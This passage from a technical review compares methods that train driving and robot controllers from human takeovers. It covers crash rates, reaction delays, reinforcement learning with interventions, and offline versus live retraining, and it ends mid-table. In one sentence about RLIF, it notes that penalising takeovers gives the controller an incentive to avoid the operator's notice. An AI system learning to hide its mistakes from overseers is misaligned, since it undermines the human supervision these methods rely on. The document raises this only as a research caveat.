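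| Driver during training | Steps | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Later success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 | – |
| HG-DAgger with human | 51,000 | 56 | 1.1 | 4.5% |
| HACO with human | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 | 14% |
| PVP with human | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |
| TD3, no human | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% |

An operator who crashes 1.3 times per 1,000 steps is unlikely to make a learner much safer than the operator. HG-DAgger had a low crash rate, but the human drove for 76 per cent of its steps and the controller learned very little. A low crash rate during training can therefore mean only that the human did most of the driving.

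HACO's results are also much worse here than in 2022, although all three of its creators worked on the newer study. The two experiments used different controls and had few repetitions, so the ranking of these methods is less certain than it appears from the figures.

Forgetting was a problem in these experiments too. Some controllers failed to accelerate at the start of a run, even after the human had shown them how several times. They forgot because pulling away takes only a few steps, and data from their own driving far outnumbered the demonstrations. Peng and colleagues therefore take half of each training batch from takeovers. In the CARLA driving simulator, removing this rule reduced the success rate from 73 to 33 per cent.

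### Predicting the danger before it happens

A human who takes over early, while the car is still safe, provides no example of what to do closer to the danger. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to address this problem. Their program predicts once a second where the car will go over the next ten steps if the controller repeats its current action. It draws this path on the screen, and the operator takes over if the path leads to a crash.

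At each step of a takeover, the controller learns to copy the human's action in the current state, as in behaviour cloning, and to prefer that action to its own in the next four predicted states, which cover 0.4 seconds. Nobody knows what the human would have done in those predicted states, so the method assumes that the same correction would still be right. Looking further ahead covers a larger number of dangerous states but makes this assumption less reliable, and four steps worked best in the tests.

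Five students with driving licences and video-gaming experience took part. Training took 12 minutes and 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them driven by the human. The controller then succeeded in 76 per cent of test runs. After the same number of steps, PVP reached 46 per cent and HACO 11 per cent, and both needed more human driving.

The path on the screen may have helped the operators, but it does not explain the whole gain. Cai and colleagues repeated the experiment with a trained network in place of the human and the same takeover rule for every method. Their method reached 80 per cent after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 56 per cent after 10,000. Without the preferences over predicted states, their method reached 42 per cent after 10,000 steps, compared with 81 per cent for the full version. Some of the same researchers built a version in which the controller requests help, *Robot-Gated Interactive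 Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, and tested it only with a network as the expert.

Faster learning has not brought a similar fall in crashes during training. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) adds an automatic safeguard that mixes a more cautious action into the controller's when it detects danger. The human can still override both. Over 30,000 training steps, this system averaged 29.1 safety violations and HACO averaged 30.1, which is no real difference given standard deviations of about 11 over five runs. On test roads without a human, both controllers still averaged more than 0.7 violations per run.

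In Wasif and colleagues' simulations, the safeguard did help against an attack that falsified the steering and acceleration commands, a fault that ordinary training does not cover. With it, the car crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of attacked runs, compared with 75 per cent for HACO, and the human had to take over in 37 per cent instead of 90 per cent.

### What carries over from a simulator

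The main strength of these experiments is that catastrophes actually happen in the simulation, so researchers can count them, repeat the training, and run an unsupervised comparison that would be unacceptable on a road. They also have time to investigate failures, as Saunders and colleagues did when they corrected their labels after the learner had already died many times.

But a simulator can also give the wrong count, because its results depend on its settings. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) found that a default setting in MetaDrive had replaced its new test roads with roads from the training set. Two methods appeared equally safe until the error was corrected. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that MetaDrive can also change the traffic each time a run restarts, even when the road stays the same. Neither finding shows that the takeover experiments have these problems.

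Time pressure is harder to reproduce. The Atari overseer could slow the game down, which nobody can do with traffic. *InterScenes* (2026), a dataset of driving situations, measures how many seconds vehicles were from a collision, assuming they kept moving as they were. The median at the closest point was 0.97 seconds in situations with a takeover and 2.99 seconds in ordinary ones. Drivers also took over when they expected trouble, so not every takeover was an emergency. But some corrections come too late to be good examples, and *Improving While Deployed* (2026) adds copies of recorded takeovers to its training data with the correction moved earlier in half-second steps.

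Crashes in simulation also have no real consequences. The human who drove alone in Peng and colleagues' experiment crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, which is one crash every 77 seconds at about ten steps a second. The simulated traffic was deliberately difficult, but people who crashed this often on a real road would soon stop driving. An operator in simulation may therefore take over later than one in a real car.

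The participants were also unusually well prepared. Cai and colleagues had theirs practise until they completed ten successful runs in a row. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) rejects training controllers from human interventions in ordinary cars because the method works well only if the human intervenes consistently, which the average driver can't be expected to do.

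## Comparisons of takeover data with demonstrations and offline retraining

A team with limited operator time must decide whether to record more demonstrations or let the controller run and collect takeovers. It must also decide whether to train the controller during the session or afterwards. Some experiments change both the data and the timing of training, which makes it hard to tell which change improved the controller.

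### Drone landings after equal numbers of episodes

Goecks and colleagues varied the training data but not when the controller trained. Four participants trained the landing controller in three ways: with demonstrations only, with takeovers only, and with demonstrations in the first half of the episodes and takeovers in the second. Each participant did this with 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes. The controller always started with random parameters and trained while the participant flew. Each finished controller then attempted 100 landings without help.

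With 20 episodes, the combined method landed successfully 90.25 per cent of the time, compared with 76.25 per cent for demonstrations alone. With 8 episodes, the figures were 74.75 and 54 per cent. Takeovers alone did worst with 8, 12 and 20 episodes, probably because the untrained controller was too erratic. The size of the combined method's advantage is uncertain because there were so few participants. At 20 episodes the standard errors were 5.63 and 2.72 points, so the 14-point gap is a little over twice its standard error if the two sets of results are independent.

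At 20 episodes, the combined method also used about 38 per cent fewer samples (1,575 instead of roughly 2,530). By these counts, a demonstration lasted about 12 seconds on average. If the ten demonstrations in the combined condition were equally long, the ten takeover episodes added only about three seconds of human steering each, on average. The participants steered less, but they still had to watch every takeover episode to the end.

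Goecks and colleagues argue that takeovers can prevent catastrophic failures, but their experiment measured only landings and the amount of data used. They did not report how many crashes the participants prevented during training.

### What a learner can take from a takeover

HG-DAgger uses takeovers in the simplest way. In round i, it stores what the human did while in control:

D_i = {(o_t, π_H(x_t)) : g(x_t) = 1}

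As before, o_t is the controller's observation, π_H(x_t) is the human's action in the full state x_t, and the gate g is 1 while the human has control. The algorithm adds D_i to all the earlier data and trains the next controller on the combined data.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with behaviour cloning and DAgger on a two-lane road with cars parked about every 30 metres, each in a random lane. All three methods started from the same controller, trained on 10,000 recorded human actions, and then received up to 2,000 more actions in each of five rounds. In simulated tests on the same eight road layouts, HG-DAgger learned from fewer human actions, improved more steadily and drove more like a human. In its last round, the driver supplied fewer than 2,000 actions because the controller no longer needed as much help.

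This DAgger baseline chose at random whether the human's command took effect. The probability that it did started at 0.85 and fell by 15 per cent after each round, to about 0.44 in the fifth. The result therefore supports giving the human uninterrupted rather than intermittent control, but it provides little evidence about DAgger with labels that an expert adds after the run.

HG-DAgger discards the stretches that the controller drove by itself. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed using those as well, because an operator who does not step in presumably finds the driving acceptable. Their method, which they developed further in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the controller picks the action with the lowest cost. Each part of a run gives a different constraint:

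- While the operator lets the controller drive, its actions are good enough: Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- Shortly before a takeover, its actions are bad: Q(s, a) > B.
- During a takeover, the human's action is better than any other action a′: Q(s, a_H) < Q(s, a′).

B is a fixed threshold, which the researchers set to 0. Training penalises the controller in proportion to how badly it breaks each constraint. For example, if an action just before a takeover has a cost Q of −0.3, the penalty is max(0, B − Q) = 0.3, so training raises the action's cost. The controller learns to stay away from the edge of the road, whereas with HG-DAgger it learns only how to get back. It also doesn't have to imitate the human where its own driving was acceptable.

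In driving tasks in simulation and on a real robot car, the method learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples, or about one minute of human control. That minute does not include the time the operator spent watching, which the method also depends on because it treats the absence of intervention as approval.

MILE replaces this fixed rule with a model of why and when people step in. As Gu and colleagues describe it, MILE learns from takeovers and from their absence. A simple calculation, which is not MILE's own formula, illustrates the benefit. Let b be the share of the controller's actions that are bad, q the chance that the operator takes over after a bad one, and f the chance of a takeover after an acceptable one. Then

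P(bad | no takeover) = b(1 − q) / [b(1 − q) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 10 per cent of the controller's actions are bad (b), and that the operator catches 90 per cent of these (q) but also takes over after 5 per cent of acceptable actions (f). Then 1.2 per cent of the actions that the operator lets pass are bad. If the operator catches only half of the bad actions, the share rises to 5.5 per cent. With the operator who catches 90 per cent, a third of all takeovers follow an acceptable action, so the learner should not treat every takeover as proof of a mistake. The accuracy of these corrections depends on how well the model estimates q and f.

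Sirius stays closer to behaviour cloning, but it weights each sample by an approximate measure of how much the human trusted the robot at that moment. In the notation of the drone experiment, it minimises

Σ_t w(c_t) · ‖π_θ(s_t) − a_t‖²

where c_t is the kind of data the sample comes from. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, tested a version that sets the weights by sampling. Takeovers make up half of all training samples, demonstrations keep their natural share up to a limit of one half, and the controller's own actions fill the rest. The half second before each takeover gets a weight of zero. Suppose that takeovers are 5 per cent of the recorded data, demonstrations 30 per cent, the controller's own actions 60 per cent and the moments before takeovers 5 per cent. Each takeover sample then counts ten times as much as it would in plain cloning, each demonstration sample the same as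 before, and each of the controller's own actions a third as much.

### Takeovers that come late

Several of these methods depend on identifying which actions led to the takeover. This is harder when the operator takes over late, because the controller has by then taken both mistaken and acceptable actions.

*Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning* (Bi, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) includes this delay in the gate. The human's action at time t responds to the danger at time t − k*, where k* is an unknown reaction delay. In a sequence of seven images from the CARLA driving simulator, the car has left its lane by the first image, but the human does not steer back until the fourth. A learner that copies only the human's actions therefore sees how to return to the lane but gets no examples of how to stay in it.

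One remedy, called backtracking, rewrites the controller's actions just before the takeover. The program keeps the last M steps in memory and treats the controller's action M steps before the takeover as correct. It then replaces the actions in between with values that change gradually from that action to the human's first one. For example, if M is 4, the wheel was straight four steps before the takeover, and the human's first steering command is −0.8, equal increments would give −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. However, nobody chose these actions, and they are probably too strong if the human steered sharply only because the correction was late.

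Their other remedy splits the controller in two. An upper network predicts a sub-goal, a compact description of the state the car should reach k steps later, and a lower network chooses the action that leads to it. During training, the sub-goal is the state the car actually reached. If the human has brought the car back into its lane by then, even a state recorded during the delay gets a sub-goal inside the lane. A larger k makes this more likely, but it also makes the right action harder to infer from the sub-goal.

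Bi and colleagues tested both remedies in a simulated town with 80 other vehicles and also ran the system on a radio-controlled truck. In their experiments, takeovers with sub-goals led to faster learning and better final performance than ordinary learning from demonstrations. The expert data in the simulator came partly from a human and partly from an automatic steering program.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the harm that delay does. They assume that an operator adds up the controller's recent errors and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold α:

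Σ c*(s_i, a_i) > α, for i from t − w to t

Here c* is the operator's own judgement of how bad an action is, and w is the number of earlier steps the operator considers. A distracted or trusting operator has a higher α. An experiment used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid robot on three datasets of equal size that differed in average delay. The controller earned a reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. Runs ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones. A trained network acted as the expert, because people can't control such a robot well enough. The experiment therefore separates the effect of delay from differences in human skill, but it doesn't show how long people's delays are.

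Human operators took part in three simulated driving tasks. The table shows how often the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side in tests without help.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Learning from Delayed Intervention | 34% | 24% | 40% |

On the highway, Expert Intervention Learning produced the fastest cars, but all of them failed. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the method's rule that driving without a takeover is good enough. When takeovers are late, the method counts some of the mistakes that led to them as good enough. Widening the window of actions counted as bad from 5 to 30 steps meant that many harmless actions were counted as bad too.

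Their own method, the last in the table, asks operators to rate how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent the crash). It then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that made a tolerant operator step in must have been worse than one that an equally or less tolerant operator let pass. From many such pairs, the program learns a cost c for every action and minimises

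c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖²

The cost term applies in all states, and the cloning term applies only where a human action a* exists.

Part of the improvement came from additional runs in which the researchers let the car drive without supervision and used the crashes as examples of what to avoid. Collecting such data on a real road would be unacceptable. Without these runs, the failure rate on the highway was 50 per cent instead of 34. It was 58 per cent when they used the intended level of delay instead of the operators' own ratings. Both rates are still well below HG-DAgger's 85 per cent.

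### More corrections or more demonstrations

Ai and colleagues made the most direct comparison of takeovers with further demonstrations. They used eight tasks, two in simulation and six on real robots, including a wheeled robot with two arms that prepared breakfast bowls and packed books. The operator holds a pair of motorised arms that follow the controller's commands, so the arms are already in the right position when a takeover begins. The operator takes control just by touching the grip.

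For each task, the researchers first trained a controller on 75 or 100 demonstrations. They then added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 runs with takeovers, which they collected in four rounds of 25 with HG-DAgger. The average success rate over the eight tasks was 25.6 per cent at the start, 58.3 per cent with more demonstrations and 93.9 per cent with takeovers. On the six real tasks, the original controllers completed 28 of 150 test runs, those with more demonstrations completed 95 and those with takeovers completed 142.

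The comparison slightly favoured demonstrations in human effort, because a person controls the robot throughout a demonstration but only for part of a takeover run. The robots had to complete tasks of two to six stages, so one weak stage was enough to make the whole task fail. Takeovers add data at that stage, whereas demonstrations also repeat everything the controller can already do. In one simulated task, opening a fridge and picking up a radio, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 200 reduced success from 39.6 to 30.4 per cent.

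In the simulated tasks, a human decided when to step in, but a program with full knowledge of the scene carried out the corrections. Those results show the value of data from the states where the human stepped in, without the errors people make when they correct. Takeovers still beat demonstrations by at least 20 percentage points on every real task, where the corrections included such errors.

Gu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction on their two-armed robot. They trained one controller on additional demonstrations and another on the same amount of data from supervised operation, for the same number of steps. The second controller made more progress on all four tasks. These experiments are consistent with the theoretical result that demonstrations can suffice, because that result doesn't establish how many demonstrations a particular robot needs.

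### Training during the session or afterwards

Gu and colleagues tested whether the timing of training mattered by comparing their live system with a version that kept the controller frozen while the operator supervised it. The frozen version collected data for the same length of time, then trained with the same objective, data-selection rules and total number of updates. Each final controller attempted each task 20 times without help.

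The two versions made equal progress on inserting a screwdriver bit and hanging a towel, and the live version made more progress on folding a towel and packing a chain. The live version had the same number of complete successes on the bit, one more on each towel task and two more on the chain. Chance could easily produce this difference of four successes in 80 runs, and Gu and colleagues call the final performance comparable. They ran each training session only once, so they can't say how much the result would vary.

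The live version clearly offers an improved controller before the session ends. In the bit task, the robot moved for 21.6 minutes over 41 successful episodes, and the operator controlled it for 48 seconds of that. The share of human control fell as the session went on. Gu and colleagues caution that learning may not be the only cause, since other things also change over a session.

Ai and colleagues tested a slower schedule. They collected 100 takeover runs either in one batch, using the original controller throughout, or in four rounds of 25, retraining after each round. The table gives average success in their two simulated tasks for four ways of using the data. "Residual" keeps the original controller and trains a second network to adjust its actions. "Clone everything" copies all recorded actions, including the controller's own.

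| Method | Fridge and radio: one batch | Fridge and radio: four rounds | Strawberries: one batch | Strawberries: four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 80.0% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 92.8% |
| Sirius, their version | 73.2% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 78.8% |
| Clone everything | 79.2% | 88.0% | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| Residual | 21.6% | 19.6% | 45.2% | 46.8% |

Four rounds were better in five of the eight comparisons, and the average gain over all eight was 2.4 points. The choice of method mattered far more. Cloning everything nearly matched HG-DAgger on the fridge task but failed almost completely on the strawberry task, probably because it also copied the controller's mistakes. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, got better results by including the controller's own actions. They label the training data by who acted, and set the label to "human" when the controller runs. On the bit task, this controller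 achieved 80 per cent of the possible progress, compared with 65 per cent without the label and 67.5 per cent when the new data contained only human actions.

Even HG-DAgger's ten-point gain from four rounds on the fridge task is less certain than it looks. Ai and colleagues tested each controller on five sets of random starting conditions. The single-batch controller succeeded 54 per cent of the time on one set and averaged 86.5 per cent on the other four, against 90 for the four-round controller. The researchers didn't retrain either controller between sets, so the results don't show how success rates would vary if the training were repeated.

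Neither experiment separates the effect of when the controller is updated from the effect of what data it learns from, because an updated controller reaches different states and the operator therefore makes different corrections. Gu and colleagues come closest because they equalised session length and training, but their two versions still learned from different takeovers. Ai and colleagues trained offline in both conditions and varied how often they released a new controller. The drone experiment instead used live training in every condition and varied the data.

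A clean test of timing would give the same recorded takeovers to two learners, one that trains as the data arrives and one that waits until the end. None of these experiments did that. The final controllers might differ little, since both learners would eventually have the same data. The stronger practical reason for live updating is its effect during data collection. An early update can spare the operator from correcting the same fault repeatedly, and it exposes the next fault while somebody is still there to correct it.

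### Small updates that leave the original controller intact

A team can also limit how much of the controller an update changes. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) freezes the original controller and trains a small add-on with about 10,000 parameters. The human nudges the robot with a hand-held virtual-reality controller instead of taking over completely, and the system adds this nudge to the robot's planned movement.

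The original controller produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in several steps. The add-on changes each adjustment:

f_new = f_θ + α · v

Here f_θ is the original adjustment, v is the learned correction and α is a gate. A second small network learns from the recordings to recognize situations like those where people intervened. It sets α to 1 in these situations and to 0 elsewhere, where the original controller acts as before.

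The researchers tested this on a robot arm with four tasks: moving a cube, pouring, turning a cup upright and inserting a part into a housing. The original controllers had learned from eight demonstrations per task. For each task, they chose four starting conditions in which the robot usually failed. They recorded ten corrected runs for each, plus five successful runs without corrections. For comparison, they retrained the whole controller on the same recordings.

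| Controller | Success in the difficult conditions | Success over 30 ordinary positions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 of 160 | 49.8% |
| With the add-on | 134 of 160 | 65.0% |
| Fully retrained | 147 of 160 | 57.5% |

Full retraining fixed more of the selected failures, but the add-on did better over the whole workspace. The gate was important for this, as success over the 30 positions was 54.2 per cent without it. The add-on also trained in 30 minutes, compared with 53 for full retraining, and used less than a quarter of the memory.

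The add-on can fail when nearby situations need opposite corrections. In the cube task, it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts at one position, apparently because it applied the correction for a nearby position. It also succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts at pouring with a smaller cup, where the object differed in shape rather than position. Full retraining succeeded every time in both cases.

Welte and colleagues trained both versions on the same recordings, so their comparison isolates the effect of what an update changes. It doesn't test when to update, because they trained both versions after the corrections were complete.

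### The case for offline retraining

Offline retraining leaves time to test a new controller before it acts without a safeguard, which matters because retraining can make it worse. Ai and colleagues produced 32 successive versions across the four methods and two simulated tasks. Seven scored lower than the version before, three of them by more than 20 points. Cloning everything reduced success on the strawberry task from 53.2 to 0.4 per cent in the first round. Their version of Sirius fell from 78.8 to 37.6 per cent in the third round and recovered in the fourth. HG-DAgger's score never fell, but a team can't know in advance which method will avoid such drops on its task.

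A short test would catch failures this large but could miss rare ones. A controller that fails in 5 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 test runs without a failure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a catastrophe happens in fewer than one run in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 runs without one. Testing every live update also takes many runs. The bit task produced about eight new versions in under an hour, and testing each one 20 times would take 160 runs, about four times the number of episodes in the session.

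Protection against forgetting depends less on timing. When Welte and colleagues retrained the whole controller on corrections alone, success over the 30 ordinary positions fell from 49.8 to 36.7 per cent. A test of only the corrected cases would have missed this drop, because the controller did very well in the conditions it had practised. Adding the five successful runs to the training data raised success to 57.5 per cent. Live systems can also mix in old data. Gu and colleagues draw one in six training samples from earlier demonstrations, but they did not test whether the robot kept its older abilities over a long period. An offline team can test every candidate controller on the same old tasks and reject any that has become worse.

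Rollback is also simpler when versions change rarely. Engineers can keep the last approved controller and restore it if the new one is faulty. A live system can save its versions too, but after many quick updates it may be unclear which one introduced the fault, and perhaps none of the saved versions has passed a full test. With an add-on like FlowCorrect's, engineers can restore the original controller just by switching the add-on off. None of these experiments tested a rollback in operation.

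Offline retraining delays improvements to the controller. For the wheeled robot, each training run took Ai and colleagues about seven hours on eight high-end processors. Until a new version is ready, the operator must still catch old faults, even if the data needed to correct them have already been collected. Live updating is a reasonable choice if a missed fault would only spoil a towel, but if it could kill someone, the comparable final results in Gu and colleagues' experiment are a reason to collect takeovers live and test each new controller before release.

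## Robot trials of reinforcement learning with takeovers

HG-DAgger trains the controller to match the operator's corrections exactly, so if the operator is clumsy, the controller learns to be clumsy too. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A controller that copies this correction learns to brake at the last moment, when it would do better to avoid getting so close. Robot arms present a similar problem, because even experts find it awkward to steer an arm with a hand-held device.

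A controller trained by reinforcement learning can become more skilled than the operator because it learns to earn reward, and some actions earn more than the operator's would have. A takeover can provide data on what happened after the human's actions, and it can also inform the reward, since it indicates that the controller was doing badly just before the human stepped in. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses takeovers in both ways. Their timing affects the reward, and the human's actions train an add-on that adjusts a fixed controller.

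### RLIF: the takeover as a penalty

Luo, Dong and colleagues start from the idea that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their method, RLIF, works as follows:

1. The controller acts while the operator watches.
2. When the operator takes over, the program gives the controller's last action a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0.
3. The operator can steer for a few steps before handing back control. The program stores these steps too.
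4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the controller on all the data to earn as much reward as possible, which means causing as few takeovers as possible.

Nobody has to write a reward for the task, and the controller doesn't have to imitate the operator. However, the controller gains an incentive to avoid the operator's notice.

The method depends on the operator stepping in at the right moments. Luo, Dong and colleagues assume that the chance of a takeover in state s is

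β if Q_ref(s, π_H(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

where π_H(s) is the operator's action, π(s) is the controller's, and δ is how much worse an action the operator tolerates. Q_ref represents the operator's judgement of how good an action is. It can be much better than the operator's own steering, just as a passenger can recognise bad driving without being a good driver. The theory requires β to be above 0.5, and the simulations used values such as 0.95.

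Let V_best be the expected total reward of the best possible controller, V_H that of the operator, and V_ref that of a controller with the skill implied by the operator's judgement. The theorem bounds how far each method can fall short of V_best:

RLIF: min(V_best − V_ref, V_best − V_H) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger: V_best − V_H + δε/(1 − γ)

Here ε measures how often the trained controller disagrees with the operator or the reference, and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Suppose V_best is 100, V_ref is 95 and V_H is 85, with δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The last term is then 5, so RLIF loses at most 10 points and DAgger at most 20.

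The theorem can't show a much larger advantage than this. In its proof, the trained controller is within δε/(1 − γ) of both the operator and the reference, so V_ref and V_H can differ by at most twice that amount, or 10 points in the example. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a very clumsy operator with excellent judgement, for whom RLIF should be most useful.

The simulations do include such operators. Trained networks of varying skill took the operator's place in several tasks, including turning a pen with a robot hand and walking. The table gives scores relative to a reference expert's score of 100.

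| Task and operator's skill | RLIF | RLIF with randomly timed takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

With the weakest operator in the walking task, RLIF reached five times the operator's own score. This advantage disappeared when the interventions were timed at random, so RLIF must have learned from when the operator stepped in. On the pen task, behaviour cloning scored 54 without any corrections, which was higher than its score after copying the weakest operator's corrections.

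The operator's judgement, rather than their steering, therefore limits performance. When Luo, Dong and colleagues kept the weakest operator in the walking task but made Q_ref less accurate, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34.

Real people don't time their takeovers quite as the theorem assumes. *Q-OIL* analysed eight people supervising a simulated robot and found that the controller's latest action was about equally good whether or not they stepped in. They tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress for a while. Penalising the last action before a takeover may therefore punish a harmless one, although reinforcement learning also passes some of the penalty back to earlier steps. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses takeovers to revise the credit given to whole stretches of poor behaviour, in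 order to assign blame more accurately.

Q-OIL's own method does nearly the opposite of RLIF. It adds a bonus b to the steps that the human controls, which encourages the controller to explore similar actions. With a single value estimate, the bonus would spread back to the mistake that caused the takeover and reinforce it. The method therefore keeps a separate estimate, Q_task, that never includes the bonus, and trains the estimate that guides the controller towards

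r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The bonus then applies only to the human's steps, not to the mistake before them.

Luo, Dong and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human operator. Starting from five mediocre demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After 20 minutes of training, including resets and pauses, it succeeded in all 20 test runs. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95 per cent of the time.

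### HIL-SERL: the takeover as data

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, use what the operator does during a takeover rather than when the takeover happens. Their system, HIL-SERL, gets its reward from a classifier that takes camera images and outputs 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. A person collects the classifier's training data, roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, by steering the robot for about five minutes.

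The system stores experience in two replay buffers, which are collections of recorded steps that the learner can reuse. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 human runs, and the training buffer holds data from training. When the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, the operator's steps go into both buffers, while the robot's own steps go only into the training buffer. Each training batch draws half its samples from each buffer, so human actions still make up a large share of the batch after the robot has practised for hours.

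From these samples the system trains a critic, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action, by minimising

(Q(s, a) − [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)])²

where a′ is the action the current controller would choose next. It then adjusts the controller to choose actions with high estimated values, with a small extra term that keeps some randomness. A human action that works well gets a high value, but the controller is free to choose a better one.

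The discount γ also makes faster success worth more. If γ is 0.98, success after 50 steps is worth 0.36 at the start of the run, and success after 25 steps is worth 0.60. Training the controller to copy a slow operator does not reward it for finishing sooner.

Luo, Xu and colleagues trained HIL-SERL on tasks such as inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf, fitting a car dashboard and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours per task, except for the belt, which took 6. The finished controllers succeeded in all 100 test runs of each task and took 5.4 seconds on average. Controllers trained by imitation learning succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time and took 9.6 seconds.

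For ten of the twelve tasks in this average, the imitation baseline was HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers, and it averaged 54.2 per cent. Takeovers were impractical in the other two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, so the baseline used only demonstrations. The gap between the baseline and reinforcement learning varied widely, from 95 against 100 per cent when clipping a cable to 2 against 100 per cent on the timing belt.

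An ablation on three tasks shows how much of this success depended on corrections. The version without corrections started with 200 demonstrations.

| Task | HIL-SERL | Without corrections | Without corrections or demonstrations | Imitation baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 100% | 48% | 0% | 29% |
| Car dashboard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Flipping an object | 100% | 100% | 0% | 46% |

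The dashboard task gives the clearest evidence for combining reinforcement learning with human corrections. Reinforcement learning without corrections never succeeded at it, imitation of corrections succeeded less than half the time, and the combination always succeeded. Corrections accounted for about half the successes with the memory card and made no difference to flipping. HIL-SERL also learned the Jenga task from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, without corrections.

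Luo, Xu and colleagues found that the robot learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches to finish the task, because the critic then overestimates future reward and training can become unstable.

### RECAP: sorting actions by their advantage

HIL-SERL trains a fairly small network for one task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, apply reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model, a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Their method, RECAP, has three steps, which they can repeat:

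1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and experts take over in some of them.
2. A second network learns a value function V, which estimates how many steps remain until success.
3. The controller trains on all the data, with a label on each action that indicates whether it was better than expected.

The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for the last step of a successful attempt, and a large negative number for the last step of a failed one. The advantage of an action at time t is

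A_t = r_t + … + r_(t+N−1) + V(o_(t+N)) − V(o_t)

where o_t is the observation at time t and N is the number of steps over which to judge the result. Suppose that V is −300, meaning 300 steps to go. If V is −220 after another 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, because the robot saved 30 steps. If V is still −300, the advantage is −50.

The label I_t is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. The controller π learns to predict actions both with and without the label, by minimising

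−log π(a_t | o_t) − α · log π(a_t | I_t, o_t)

where α sets the weight of the second term. In operation, the label is always positive, so the controller produces the kind of action that went well in training. Gu and colleagues' label records who acted, whereas this one can also mark the robot's own actions as good.

RECAP makes an exception for human corrections, which it always labels positive, whatever their estimated advantage. If an operator hesitates for 50 steps, the controller learns that hesitating was good. Amin and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that experts always correct well, but they also write that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle things such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone. The operator's skill therefore still limits what the controller learns from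 a correction, but the controller can improve beyond that limit by learning from the robot's own attempts.

The final controller, π∗0.6, folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. It more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) on espresso and mixed laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations for each task. In one run, it made espresso for 13 hours.

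Reinforcement learning clearly helped in these trials, but these results combine corrections with the robot's own attempts, so they don't isolate the effect of takeovers. Two other experiments used no takeovers. In one, throughput in folding T-shirts and shorts rose by 50 per cent after two rounds of 300 attempts each. In the other, a stricter test in which a shirt's collar had to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97 per cent. Box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers in each round, and its throughput fell at first and then doubled.

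RECAP also updates its controller between batches of data, not during a session, so it is a form of offline retraining.

### The same methods in other laboratories

In 2026, two teams compared their own methods with HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger and SiLRI. SiLRI, from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), adjusts how closely the controller must imitate the human in each state according to how uncertain the human's actions are there.

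*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave all methods the same 20 demonstrations for each of five tasks. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three tasks. The table gives success rates without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | The team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (ReF-HIL) | 87% | 17% | 55% | 100% |
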